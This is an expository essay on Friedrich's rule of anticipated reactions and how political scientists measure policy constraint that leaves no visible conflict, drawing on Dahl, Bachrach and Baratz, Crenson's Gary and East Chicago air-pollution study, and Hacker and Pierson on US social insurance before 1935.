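# Anticipated reactions and the measurement of policy constraint through non-events

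## Anticipated reactions and why constraint leaves few traces

An anticipated reaction is a response that one political actor expects from another and adjusts to in advance, so the other does not have to act. A finance ministry that expects manufacturers to move abroad if it raises a tax may decide not to raise it. The manufacturers then stay, and newspapers have nothing to report. If the ministry decided because of that expectation, the manufacturers constrained policy, perhaps without knowing it, as surely as if they had defeated a bill in parliament.

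Carl Friedrich, a German-born political scientist at Harvard, named this the rule of anticipated reactions in 1937. It makes power hard to study, because the usual evidence of power is conflict, such as contested votes, vetoes, lobbying campaigns or capital leaving a country. When officials anticipate reactions well, there is little conflict to observe. The researcher is left with a *non-event*, something that did not happen, such as a bill that nobody drafted, and constraint may or may not be the reason. To show that constraint was the cause, the researcher has to establish a *counterfactual*, here what the government would have done had it not feared the reaction.

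Researchers have tried to measure how anticipated reactions constrain policy by comparing cities, reading officials' papers, asking ministers about options they dropped and watching share prices around elections, among other methods. Anyone who wanted to know whether governments' choices were narrowing as their economies came to rely on production run by AI systems would also have to look for constraint that leaves few traces.

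### Friedrich's rule

Friedrich set out the rule of anticipated reactions in his textbook *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). He argued that most influence shapes what people do without any visible change of course, because the person being influenced anticipates how the other will respond. He thought a parliament's influence on a government was as hard to determine as a courtesan's on a king.

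Friedrich's main example came from the British Foreign Office. When asked how far public opinion affected foreign policy, Sir Eyre Crowe, one of the Office's senior permanent officials, could think of only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, on which it had forced a change of policy. His answer implied that the public had little influence. Friedrich thought Crowe had miscounted, because officials discussed almost daily how the public or Parliament would react to particular moves. They usually guessed right, so they seldom had to retreat. The small number of retreats is therefore evidence that officials guessed well, but it can't be used to measure how much their guesses had changed policy.

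The second example is British policy before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, hesitated to make clear where Britain would stand in a European war. The French statesman Raymond Poincaré, among others, considered that hesitation a major cause of the war. Friedrich traced it to Grey's fear of Liberal opinion. Grey believed that the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that Britain was ready to fight beside France and Russia. Crowe bitterly opposed the hesitation. Writing in the 1930s, Friedrich reported that considered opinion agreed with Crowe that the policy was wrong and with Grey that the cabinet would have had to resign. Grey's fear was therefore probably justified, and the public influenced policy without acting.

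The rule as Friedrich worded it is narrower than its name suggests. He wrote that where we see someone force the reversal of a decision, the whole context is "likely to be permeated by the influence" of whoever forced it. By this rule, Venezuela, which Crowe offered as a sign of the public's weakness, is a sign of its strength, because officials who have had to back down once will probably consult the same people's wishes the next time. This inference from one visible event to many invisible ones is only probable, and it can't be made where officials have never misjudged a reaction, because there is no reversal to reason from. Friedrich devoted a chapter of *Man and His Government* (1963) to influence and the rule. Later writers have mostly used the name for the anticipation itself, whether or not anyone has seen a reversal.

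### What a record of wins conceals

The obvious way to measure power is to count who gets their way. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, gave this approach its most exact form. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), began from the intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He expressed the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

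M = p₁ − p₂

Let p₁ be the chance that B responds in a given way if A acts, and p₂ the chance of the same response if A does nothing. Suppose the Senate votes to raise taxes with probability 0.4 after the president appeals for it on television and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The president's power over that vote through a televised appeal is p₁ − p₂, or 0.3.

Dahl and two colleagues applied the idea to 34 US senators who had served continuously from 1946 to 1954. The measure required a record of what each senator did *before* a vote, but nobody had kept one, so they used his recorded vote as a substitute for his earlier efforts. A senator scored well if the Senate tended to pass what he voted for and reject what he voted against. Dahl saw that this could produce what he called the problem of the chameleon. Suppose a senator takes no position on anything, guesses which way the majority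 will go and votes with it. If he always guesses right, every bill he supports passes and every bill he opposes fails, so a simple version of the measure gives him the maximum score of 1 even though he has influenced nobody.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes the same problem in dealings between presidents and Congress. A president who submits only bills that most lawmakers find acceptable may see Congress enact every one of them. An observer who counts victories will conclude that he dominates Congress, when he may be limiting each request to what Congress will accept. Another president who submits bolder bills and loses half of them could easily change the law more. More data on the fate of bills would not help, because the president chose which bills to send with Congress in mind, and the ones that would reveal the constraint are those he never sent.

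In a footnote, Bachrach and Baratz add a converse, the "rule of misanticipated reactions". Someone grudgingly conforms to what he thinks another person wants, then finds that he misread the other's wishes or that the other never meant to punish him. The rule is optimistic in assuming that he finds out. A government that drops a bill out of fear never tests whether the fear was justified, so it can stay wrong for decades.

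Much of this constraint would not count as power under Bachrach and Baratz's strict definition. They required a conflict of values, compliance out of fear of a sanction, and a clear understanding by the person under threat of what the other side expects of him. An investor who has never heard of the bill has communicated nothing about it to anyone. Either the definition is too narrow or much political constraint should be called something else. Friedrich's "influence" is the obvious candidate, but changing the term doesn't make the constraint easier to measure.

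### When the response comes before the act

Anticipated reactions pose a more basic problem than missing data, because they conflict with the idea that power is a kind of causation. Herbert Simon took this view, on which saying that A has power over B means that A's behaviour causes B's. In the encyclopedia article *Power*, Dahl (1968) reads Simon's 1953 article on observing and measuring political power as making some action by A a necessary condition of B's response. Causes come before their effects, and Dahl's own 1957 definition required A's attempt to precede B's response, however short the lag. Anticipated reactions break this order. Suppose a government drops a bill in March because it fears that capital will leave in September, but the capital stays. The capital flight never happened, so it cannot have caused the government to drop the bill.

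Dahl describes a senator who regularly votes to please the president, hoping that the president will make him a federal judge if he loses his seat. The president has never spoken to him about it. The immediate cause of the vote is the senator's expectation, which comes from whatever taught him how presidents treat their friends and need not involve any act of this president. If we describe the case only in terms of acts, the senator controls the president, because his loyalty brings about the appointment. By the same reasoning, a courtier who earns a dukedom by pleasing the king controls the king.

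Dahl responded by distinguishing between having power and exercising it. The king has power because he can grant the dukedom, and the courtier complies without the king having to act. But Dahl saw that if A has power whenever B attributes an intention to A and acts on it, a researcher need study only B's perceptions, and could find as many power structures as there are people with different ideas about who is powerful.

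The political scientist Jack Nagel objected in *Some questions about the concept of power* (1968) that Dahl's conditions exclude anticipated reactions altogether, because they require a positive action by the power holder and a demonstrable connection to the person influenced. In his 1975 book, *The Descriptive Analysis of Power*, he offered a fuller solution, defining power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. The cause is now what the powerful actor prefers rather than what it does, so it comes before the effect. For example, investors prefer low taxes in January, officials form an expectation about them in February, and the bill dies in March. The counterfactual is also easier to state, since we can ask whether the officials would have gone ahead if investors had been indifferent to the tax.

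The question is hard to answer because neither preferences nor beliefs about them can be observed directly. The sociologists Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, point out that Nagel built his theory on subjective expected utility, in which a person weights the value of each possible outcome by the probability he assigns to it. Compliance then depends on the sanctions B expects, whatever A actually does. Samuel and Zelditch list direct experience, a third party's report, dealings with similar people, and the traditions in which people grow up as sources of such expectations. A finance minister can therefore fear capital flight without having lived through it.

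Samuel and Zelditch also propose that as expectations settle, power has more effect and becomes less visible, with fewer demands, threats and penalties. They acknowledge that this began as an intuition about power between individuals and that they built their theory to imply it, so it is not evidence about states and investors. If it does apply to them, open conflict should cluster early in a relationship or after a shock, and strong constraint would appear as a long calm.

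A long period without conflict can also result from luck. *Power and Luck* (2012), an essay on the website of the political theorist Steven Lukes, describes Brian Barry's distinction between luck and decisiveness. Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try. On his account, an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome. Employers are lucky if no party in their country wants to tax them. If a hostile government wants to tax them but doesn't dare, they enjoy the same low rate, also without trying, but their position is quite different. The difference appears only when someone opposes them, or when a researcher can find out what the government would have liked to do.

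### What officials want and what they propose

A *sincere preference* is the policy an actor would choose if it feared no one's reaction. A *strategic preference* is the policy it asks for after allowing for what it thinks is achievable. The *proposal gap* is the distance between officials' sincere preference and what they propose. A government's *policy space* is the set of policies it could adopt without consequences it regards as unbearable. The boundary of that space therefore depends partly on what officials believe. It can move because investors have changed, or because officials have changed their minds about investors whose behavior is the same as before.

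These definitions apply beyond business. Grey's proposal gap, for example, came from the Liberal public. But research on constraint in market economies has dealt heavily with firms and investors, which can affect policy in two ways. *Instrumental power* is influence through deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donations and ties to parties. *Structural power* is influence that comes from others' dependence on one's investment or production, and it requires no lobbying.

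The best-known account of structural power is Charles Lindblom's, in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison". Lindblom argued that in a market economy, owners and managers decide how much to invest, where to build and how many people to hire, while voters hold governments responsible for the results. A government can forbid a firm to do something far more easily than it can order one to invest, so it has to offer inducements. When a reform lowers expected profits, managers cut back for ordinary commercial reasons, unemployment rises, and the government loses votes. Nobody needs to conspire, or even to intend a political effect. Officials who understand this sequence will avoid setting it off, so they may never draft the reform. The argument explains how constraint could be strong yet leave few traces, but it does not show that this is always the case. Large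 companies lose political fights fairly often. In 2018, for example, they failed to get the Dutch tax on dividends abolished. A useful theory has to specify when dependence on private investment constrains a government.

In practice, instrumental and structural power are hard to distinguish. A lobbyist who tells a minister that a plant will close uses instrumental power to shape the minister's beliefs about structural power. If the minister later drops a tax without further lobbying, that earlier conversation may still have influenced the decision.

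### A levy of 4%

Suppose a government wants to impose a levy on firms. Each percentage point of levy is worth 2 units to the government, up to its ideal rate of 10%. It believes that firms will put up with 4%. Above that, it expects each further point to add 5 percentage points to the chance of a reaction, such as a wave of closures, that would make it lose 50 units. Each point above 4% therefore brings a gain of 2 units and an expected loss of 2.5 (5% of 50).

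| Levy | Gain | Chance of reaction | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8 | 0% | 0 | 8 |
| 6% | 12 | 10% | 5 | 7 |
| 8% | 16 | 20% | 10 | 6 |
| 10% | 20 | 30% | 15 | 5 |

The government's sincere preference is a 10% levy, but it proposes 4%, so the proposal gap is 6 points. Parliament passes the levy, no firm protests, and no factory closes. Anyone who scores the episode by wins and losses will record that the government got everything it asked for, and will miss that it gave up more than half of the levy it wanted before making the proposal.

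Dahl's encyclopedia article also describes a measure of power by the economist John Harsanyi, which suits this case better than counting wins. It uses A's cost of influencing B and B's cost of refusing. If the government refuses to stop at 4% and goes to 10%, its expected loss is 15 units, while the firms have spent nothing. By this measure, the firms have considerable power. But the calculation requires the government's private estimate of the risk, which is not in the public record of the levy.

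Suppose instead that the fear is mistaken and no rate up to 10% would provoke a reaction. The government then collects 8 units when it could have collected 20. As before, it proposes 4%, the levy passes, and the firms stay quiet. Officials may even cite the firms' silence as proof that they judged the limit well.

The mistake can take either of the forms in Bachrach and Baratz's footnote, and Nagel's definition treats them differently. If the firms would not have minded a 10% levy, their preferences did not produce the low rate, and on Nagel's definition they had no power over it, although the government was still constrained. If they would have hated the levy but had no intention of closing anything, their preferences did shape the outcome through the officials' belief, and they had power even though they never threatened to close. Evidence that a government held back out of fear therefore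 does not establish that anyone had power over it.

In the example, the government's choice depends on whether the feared chance per point is above or below 4%, since 4% of 50 is the 2 units that a point is worth. A government that put the chance at 3% would propose its ideal of 10%, for an expected 11 units. One that put it at 15% would stop at 4%, just as the government in the example does at 5%. The proposal gap therefore measures how much policy was given up, but it is a poor measure of how frightened anybody was. A slight shift in opinion inside a ministry can open or close the whole gap, while a large one can leave it unchanged. The change is this abrupt because the example is linear. Real costs probably rise more gradually, but even then equal gaps could conceal quite different fears.

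### Four readings of a silence

An outsider who sees only the 4% levy, and nobody asking for more, can explain the silence in four ways.

The least interesting explanation is that nobody wanted a higher levy. The government's ideal was 4%, no party or union wanted more, and the proposal gap is zero. In Barry's terms, the firms were lucky. Researchers who study constraint tend to pass over this explanation too quickly because they usually start with a policy they think somebody should have wanted.

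Officials may also have considered a higher levy and thought it unwise because it would raise little money or fall on the wrong people. This is hard to separate from fear of a reaction. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a soldier who halts at an armed sentry's order but might have halted even if the sentry had no gun. The distinction is even harder to draw with taxes. An official who opposes a levy because investment would fall will call that sound economics, but a fall in investment is a reaction by investors. If it decided the matter, the case belongs under anticipated reactions, whatever the official calls it. A useful test is whether the official would still object if firms were certain to stay and keep investing.

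The officials may have wanted 10% but feared what would follow, as in the example. Any evidence of this would be in what people said and wrote before they settled on a proposal, such as a higher figure in an early draft or a memorandum on capital flight, or in a minister's later admission. But an official who knows the limits well may never write the higher figure down.

A coalition partner may also have vetoed the higher levy in private, or a committee chairman may have kept it off the agenda. Bachrach and Baratz call it a *nondecision* when an issue or option is kept from reaching the point of open decision, and political scientists have argued at length over whether anyone can study such things. A private veto is at least an act by a particular person on a particular day, and evidence of it may survive in a letter or in somebody's memory. Pure anticipation need not involve any act by the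 people whose reaction officials fear.

The reason a policy is not proposed can also change over time. A ministry that shelves a levy year after year because investors would object may recruit people who have never seen the case for it, and its officials may eventually come to believe sincerely that the levy is a bad idea. If an interviewer asked them then, they would truthfully say that nobody had pressured them.

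## Air pollution in Gary and East Chicago: comparing cities where an issue did and did not arise

If two towns have the same problem and only one acts on it, the differences between them suggest where to look for an explanation of the other's inaction. Matthew Crenson, an American political scientist, took this approach in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), where he examined why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. The book is based partly on his 1969 University of Chicago dissertation on "non-issues" in city politics.

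### Two steel towns in Indiana

Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring cities near the southern end of Lake Michigan. According to Crenson, they were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clear its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

Crenson attributed the thirteen-year delay to two differences between the cities. U.S. Steel had built and dominated Gary, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its ordinance. In a programme by the Indiana public broadcasters WFIU/WTIU (2026), an interviewee says that even the small tool and die businesses all over Gary depended on U.S. Steel. If the company had cut back in response to a smoke ordinance, people who had never worked in the mill could have lost their livelihoods.

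In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes describes U.S. Steel's influence in Gary as changing over time. For years nobody raised the issue of air pollution, because people expected the company to object. Campaigners then raised it but got nowhere for several more years. When the city finally legislated, largely because the state or federal government might otherwise step in, the company still influenced the ordinance's contents. Yet Crenson found that U.S. Steel had seldom intervened directly, and that its "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" had been enough to suppress the issue.

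One campaigner recalled executives who would nod sympathetically, agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" the campaigner said. An open refusal would have given the campaigners an opponent and local politicians a reason to take sides. But the story also somewhat weakens the claim that U.S. Steel did not act, because an executive who hears campaigners out and stays noncommittal is doing something, possibly on instructions. Crenson has better evidence that the company rarely entered the public argument than that it had no strategy for staying out of it.

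### From two dates to a cause

This comparison uses John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two cases are alike in every respect but one, and their outcomes differ, that difference is at least part of the cause. Both cities had heavy smoke, so smoke alone cannot explain why only one of them acted in 1949. Their populations were similar, so the explanation probably doesn't lie in who lived there. The cities differed in whose reaction officials had to consider. In Gary a single company could damage the whole local economy, whereas in East Chicago any one company could do less harm by leaving, and its competitors would have remained. The difference in expected reactions is therefore the candidate cause, and the thirteen years are a rough measure of its effect.

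The comparison works only if the people of Gary wanted clean air about as much as the people of East Chicago did, at least if they could have had it without losing their jobs. The cities must also be alike in everything else that affects smoke regulation, but their party organisations differed. Finally, the number of employers must have affected regulation through what officials expected. A one-company town may also have fewer people with the independence and spare time to start a civic campaign, which would keep the issue from arising even if nobody at city hall was afraid.

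The comparison also assumes that one city's choice did not affect the other's, which is doubtful for neighbouring cities. After 1949, officials in Gary could see how smoke control affected East Chicago. Its mills went on making steel, which should have calmed any general fear that regulation drives steelmakers away, yet Gary waited thirteen years to follow. Perhaps its officials thought U.S. Steel would behave differently from the companies in East Chicago, or perhaps they paid no attention to what happened there. Fear of the company may also explain less of the delay than Crenson believed.

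Even if all the assumptions hold, the gap between the two dates measures only part of the constraint. If Gary's officials weakened their 1962 ordinance because they expected U.S. Steel to react, the gap misses that effect. East Chicago's officials had steel companies to worry about too, and may have asked for less than they wanted. The comparison therefore measures only how much more constrained Gary was than East Chicago, and would not detect any constraint if officials in both cities had been equally afraid.

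### Fifty-one cities

With only two cities, Crenson could not separate the effect of a dominant company from that of a strong party, so he tested his explanation on 51 American cities. The National Opinion Research Center helped to collect the data, and the sociologist Robert Crain did more of that work than Crenson. They used interviews with political leaders in each city to measure local industry's reputed power and the "issue-ness" of air pollution, meaning how far it had become a political issue.

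Crenson first showed that neither a city's pollution level nor its social make-up fully explained how it treated the problem. He then found that dirty air was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. The same was true where industry said nothing about pollution, which fits the campaigner's complaint in Gary. Strong party organisations also generally held the issue back. Crenson argued that clean air benefits everyone a little, whereas party machines deal in specific favours, and that the costs of control fall on a few firms with strong reason to resist. Where industry was reputed to be powerful, however, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because party leaders could gain from bargaining with industry.

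He also found that cities preoccupied with business and industrial development tended to ignore dirty air. Many scholars of local politics had assumed instead that issues rise and fall independently of one another. If a campaign for new factories crowds out a campaign for clean air, a researcher studying the politics of factories will see plenty of open argument and have no reason to suspect that another issue is missing.

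The association between reputation and silence is hard to interpret because either could cause the other. Leaders who notice that nobody challenges the local steel company may conclude that it is powerful, in which case the silence produces the reputation. Industry's own silence may also result from the absence of the issue, since firms have little reason to talk about pollution where nobody has raised it. Interviews from a single period can't establish which came first. The sequence is clearer in Gary, because U.S. Steel had dominated the city since its founding.

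Critics had also long complained that a reputation for power is a poor guide to actual power. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) recalls a study of Seattle in which Delbert Miller asked who was influential and identified a power structure of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a proposed right-to-work law, the most important issue decided during the research, but they were afraid to say so in public, and the measure was defeated. In this case, the supposedly powerful were the ones anticipating a reaction. The example weakens any study that uses reputation as a measure of power, but it is less of a problem for Crenson's, in which reputation itself is supposed to keep an issue from arising.

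### Why Lukes thought the counterfactual was justified

Lukes argued that any claim that A exercised power over B depends on a counterfactual, namely that B would otherwise have acted differently. In an open conflict, we can assume that the loser would otherwise have done what it fought for. Without one, a researcher has to find other grounds for the counterfactual and also identify how A prevented B from acting differently.

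Lukes thought that Crenson had met both requirements. There is good reason to suppose that people would rather not be poisoned, and that judgement hardly depends on the observer's politics. Comparable people elsewhere had chosen cleaner air where industry had less power or none. As for the means, Crenson had testimony about how U.S. Steel's reputation and evasiveness discouraged anyone from pressing the matter. Lukes called this a "double non-event", in which a company's inaction leads to the absence of a political issue, and thought that a researcher could in principle connect the two.

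Lukes claimed that the people of Gary would prefer not to be poisoned, provided that clean air did not mean unemployment, and he repeated that condition. It sets aside the very fear a one-company town would have, but it suits the question of whether Gary was constrained. To answer that question, we should ask what its people would have chosen had they been certain that U.S. Steel would keep the mill running. But Lukes defined power as affecting people contrary to their interests, and under that definition the condition is a real weakness, because a steelworker who knows the risks and still puts his wages before his health may be judging his interests correctly.

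Lukes also discusses outcomes with more than one sufficient cause, and Gary may be such a case. If the party organisation would have ignored clean air anyway, U.S. Steel's reputation might have been enough to stop an ordinance, yet removing it would have changed nothing. But if, as the survey suggests, a strong party improves the issue's chances where industry looks powerful, then Gary's party should, if anything, have been pushing the issue forward, and the company becomes the likelier obstacle. An interaction found among 51 cities is limited evidence for this conclusion, but it helps address a weakness in the two-city comparison.

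### Can anyone study what does not happen?

Nelson Polsby, a political scientist who defended studying power through actual decisions, had stated the main objection in 1963, well before Crenson's book. Infinitely many things could have happened in place of any event, so somebody has to choose which non-events deserve an explanation. Polsby would accept outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get, but not outcomes that an outsider picked without regard to what residents wanted. If residents pursued their goals openly, he thought, ordinary research on decisions had a reasonable chance of finding those goals.

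The paired design largely answers this objection. Crenson didn't have to invent an ordinance that Gary ought to have passed, because East Chicago had passed one. Once campaigners appeared in Gary, their goal also met Polsby's test. Ordinary research on decisions could still have missed the constraint, because a researcher who followed the campaigners would have found a sympathetic company, no fight, and no decision to score. The objection is stronger for the years before anyone campaigned, when nearly all the evidence of constraint has to come from the comparison with East Chicago.

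Wolfinger went further, arguing that the idea of nondecisions rests on unrealistic assumptions about politics and requires data that are hard or impossible to get. He thought even the data researchers could collect would not support sensible conclusions about who holds power. As Lukes reports the argument, if a theory predicts that people in some situation will demand a change and they don't, their silence could mean either that somebody's power stopped them or that the theory was wrong about them. Wolfinger also wrote that nobody had yet done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. His article appeared in December 1971, the same year as Crenson's book.

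Wolfinger's own footnotes suggest a less gloomy view of the availability of data. He reports that when he studied Richard Lee, the mayor of New Haven, he learned of Lee's constant concern with the next election by watching the mayor and his chief assistants at work. That concern is anticipation of the voters' reaction, so such evidence does exist, although few researchers get that close to a mayor and it is difficult to recover years later.

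The political scientist Frederick Frey replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review* with *Comment* (1971), which divided the research into two phases. The researcher first uses theory and comparison to work out where attempts at influence should have occurred, and then looks for whatever prevented them. This deals with Wolfinger's dilemma better than a general theory of interests can. If similar people in East Chicago supported smoke control, the prediction about Gary is less likely to have been mistaken. But the first phase can only identify a puzzling absence. Researchers need separate evidence of what stopped people, such as the campaigner's account of U.S. Steel, before they can attribute that absence to power.

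In *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* (1971), Wolfinger agreed with Frey on a good deal. He credited Frey with separating nondecisions from the ideological setting in which their advocates usually discussed them. He also accepted that researchers who study only open conflict miss many exercises of power, and said he knew of nobody who had disputed this. As evidence, he cited Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, which counted a proposal adopted without opposition as a sign of its sponsor's power. This is a poor defence, because Dahl's measure has the same flaw as counting a president's victories in Congress.

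Wolfinger and Frey also agreed that the procedures recommended by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who had introduced the idea of nondecisions, were unsatisfactory. By then Bachrach and Baratz had tried these procedures themselves.

### Baltimore

Bachrach and Baratz's book *Power and Poverty* (1970) reports field research on anti-poverty policy and racial politics in Baltimore. Critics had asked how anyone could show that a non-event exists, and Bachrach and Baratz conceded that the complaint was basically fair. In response, they redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests, which makes it something researchers can observe rather than a non-event.

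The Baltimore study describes how the mayor and business leaders made selected appointments, set up task forces and backed certain welfare measures. These steps kept the still unformed demands of Black residents from becoming a political threat. The study also traces how Black residents gained access to city politics through open struggle, including a riot.

Wolfinger complained that under this definition a decision-maker commits a nondecision every time he wins. Bachrach and Baratz had counted as nondecisions both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on task forces. They even counted the main business association's support for racial integration, on the ground that it helped keep middle-class and militant Black residents apart. They made almost no use of their own survey of residents and gave no figures on who benefited from city policy. Lukes, by contrast, thought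 the study superficial because it looked only at individual decisions and neglected the inactivity and institutional weight that had long kept Black residents from even trying to enter politics.

Lukes's complaint is the more serious one for measuring anticipated reactions. Looking for acts of suppression can reveal a mayor who shelves a proposal by sending it to a task force, but it would reveal very little in Gary during the years when, on Crenson's account, nobody had made a proposal.

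In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Geoffrey Debnam, a political scientist in New Zealand, traced the trouble to the concept of nondecisions itself. He argued that it fails to separate covert control, in which somebody deliberately keeps an issue down, from a general "mobilization of bias", in which established procedures and assumptions favour some interests over others. He admired Crenson's ingenuity but objected that the survey reduced 51 communities to "little more than statistical artifacts". In his view, a community's inaction concerns power if someone can show that it was intentional. A mayor who shelves an ordinance for fear of U.S. Steel would meet this test, but a town where nobody raises the idea would not, even if nobody raises it because everyone grew up knowing who owned the mill.

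Bachrach and Baratz (1975), in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, called Debnam's position contradictory because he held both that ordinary decision-making analysis could observe such acts and that they were nonevents which nobody could observe. But they also praised Crenson's book as first-rate and suspected that their own notion of interest, which relied on what people themselves felt they wanted, was too narrow to explain a community with no visible dissent.

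### What historians found in Gary

The historian Andrew Hurley later reconstructed the politics of pollution in Gary from 1945 to 1980 in *Environmental Inequalities* (1995), using newspapers, government studies, and local and union archives. Separate chapters deal with middle-class, working-class and African American environmentalism, and another with the rise and fall of a coalition. Organised demand for a cleaner city therefore existed, at least in the later part of the period. Residents' complaints differed by class and race, as did the pollution they lived with, which makes it harder to keep treating "the people of Gary" as a single actor with one suppressed preference.

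According to a 2019 coursework summary of Crenson's book, residents in the 1940s put jobs ahead of clean air. If so, the public demand for clean air that his argument needs was weak when East Chicago acted, and Gary's officials may have been giving people what they wanted. But families in East Chicago lived on steel wages too, so a preference for jobs doesn't by itself explain why the two cities differed. It would if jobs felt less secure in Gary because one company provided most of them. In that case, residents themselves would have been anticipating the company's reaction.

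An issue may also fail to arise because it lacks a sponsor. *The Politics of Air Pollution* (Gonzalez, 2005) gives the leading role in clean air policy to locally oriented economic elites, who profit from a city's growth. On this view, Gary could have stayed silent because no business interest stood to gain from cleaner air, even if nobody was afraid to raise the issue.

There is also evidence that companies in the area did not always rely on reputation. Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* quotes Carl Weigand, an air pollution official dealing with a smelter in nearby Hammond and Whiting in 1969. He said that a company sometimes had only to call a councilman or city hall and mention that it could move the operation, and the rules would go unenforced. Weigand was talking about enforcement, so even the date of an ordinance may be a poor guide to when the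 air got cleaner. Such a call is also a threat, even if made casually. If U.S. Steel's managers made such calls in the 1950s, what Crenson took for the effect of reputation was partly private pressure, and the comparison with East Chicago would not reveal the difference.

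## American social insurance before and after 1935: moving a decision beyond employers' reach

A smelter can escape Hammond's rules by moving to another town, but it would have to go abroad to escape a national rule. If fear of relocation holds policy back, moving a decision to a larger jurisdiction should bring out some of the proposals that local officials had been afraid to make. Something close to this happened in the United States in the 1930s, when much of the responsibility for social insurance passed from the states to the federal government.

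In *Business Power and Social Policy*, the political scientists Hacker and Pierson (2002) studied employers' power by comparing American policy before, during and after the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's Depression-era reform programme. They argue that employers dominated social policy before 1929, lost much of their influence in the early 1930s and never fully regained it.

### Losing the vote and setting the choice

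Hacker and Pierson explain the measurement problem with a diagram of six policies on a line, ordered A0, A1, A2, B2, B1 and B0 from left to right. Actor A prefers policies further left, and actor B prefers policies further right. Suppose Congress chooses B2 over B1. A has won the vote, but both options were in B's half of the line. B could lose every vote of this kind and still never get a policy further left than B2. To judge who is powerful, we need to know why A0, A1 and A2 never came up.

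Laws passed over employers' opposition could have little effect, as old-age pensions in the 1920s show. By 1929 six states had passed pension laws, and a tally of bills would count these as six defeats for the employers who opposed them. But reformers had got the laws passed only by letting each county decide whether to take part. About 1,000 people nationwide received a pension, at a total cost of about $200,000.

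As with the 4% levy, the absence of the other options has several possible explanations. Choosing between them requires a theory of when employers would be expected to have power.

### When a threat to leave is credible

Charles Lindblom compared the market to a prison. His critics pointed out that market economies have very different welfare states, which a constraint that is the same everywhere can't explain. Hacker and Pierson replied that structural power, the influence employers have because others depend on their investment, varies, and they set out four propositions about it.

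- Structural power rises and falls with how credible officials find the threat of disinvestment. A firm whose assets are hard to move has less of it.
- The prospect of lost investment is only a signal. It can put a problem on the agenda or rule an option out, but it can't tell officials which policy would keep investors happy. The details of a law depend more on instrumental power, such as lobbying.
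- Only policies that people expect to reduce profits set off the signal.
- Firms differ, so a law that hurts some may help others, and the signal is then mixed.

They added that employers should have the most structural power where states make social policy, because capital moves between states more easily than between countries. This can be tested against the period before the Depression, when states should have passed laws that employers wanted or barely noticed and rejected laws that raised their costs, especially where there was a lot of industry to lose.

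### What the states passed and what they rejected

Workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers without a lawsuit, was the main success of the period. Injury suits were expensive and unpredictable, and most firms wanted to be rid of them. In 1910 the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) sent questionnaires to 25,000 employers, and 95% favoured automatic compensation. Compensation laws spread rapidly from that year.

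Pensions for mothers also spread. Few people expected mothers of young children to work for wages, so the pensions hardly affected the labour market, and counties kept them small. Forty-one states had limited women's working hours by 1921, which most employers could tolerate. Minimum wages for women were likely to cost employers more. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia adopted them, but most of these states had little industry. In the industrial Midwest and Northeast, only Massachusetts did so, and it relied on publicity to enforce the law. No state created old-age, health or unemployment insurance before 1929.

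The pattern fits, but the argument would be circular if it inferred from a law's passage that the law can't have bothered employers much. The 1910 questionnaire avoids this problem because it records what employers wanted beforehand. For the other laws, Hacker and Pierson rely more on features visible in advance, such as a law's likely cost and whether it helped people who would otherwise be looking for work.

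Workmen's compensation is a slightly awkward example of success because the United States was the last of fifteen rich countries to adopt it. Employers came to support it late, which may explain part of the delay, but political authority in most states was also so fragmented that even a popular bill needed an unusually large majority. The weakness of American social policy therefore can't be attributed entirely to fear of employers' reactions.

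Lobbying alone could also have produced this list of successes and failures. The historian Roy Lubove, whom Hacker and Pierson quote, blamed the failure of old-age pensions mainly on opposition stirred up by business organisations, a form of instrumental power. Geography provides better evidence that officials feared relocation and lost trade. Montana, isolated and with almost no industry, was the only state where most counties opted into the pension scheme. Pacific coast states, then fairly remote from the national market, met little complaint when they passed some measures that employers further east fought hard. Industrial states often exempted the industries most vulnerable to competitors elsewhere.

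Reformers also spent years on model statutes and interstate compacts, which were meant to get many states to act together. The effort was nearly hopeless because twenty-two legislatures met for sixty days or less in each two-year session, and southern states that hoped to attract factories had no reason to sign. Reformers' persistence suggests that they saw competition between states, and not just local lobbying, as an obstacle. State commissions regularly cited this competition too, but that is weaker evidence because anyone who disliked reform could use it as an excuse.

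States were eager to spend on things that might attract business, so a general dislike of government would not explain the record either. Education and highways took 41.5% of state and local spending in 1902 and 52.1% in 1927, while public welfare's share fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. Welfare spending still grew about fourfold in dollars, from $37 million to $157 million, so legislators could spend on the poor, though they were reluctant to.

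### What else changed in the 1930s

By 1933 a third of American workers had no job. Democrats had won 311 House seats in the 1932 elections to the Republicans' 116. In 1934 Roosevelt's officials were drafting the Social Security Act, which became law in 1935 and created national old-age insurance, a system of state unemployment insurance, and federal grants for state aid to the elderly poor and dependent children. Employers' structural power had fallen because the decision was now made in Washington, but so much else had changed that a simple comparison of 1929 with 1935 is weak evidence of why the Act passed.

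It helps to separate the level of government from the date.

| Period | States | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1929 | Easy for firms to move away; no old-age, health or unemployment insurance | Harder for firms to move away; no such insurance |
| 1929 to 1935 | Depression and rising public demand; Wisconsin alone starts unemployment insurance before federal action is imminent | Depression and rising public demand; Social Security Act |

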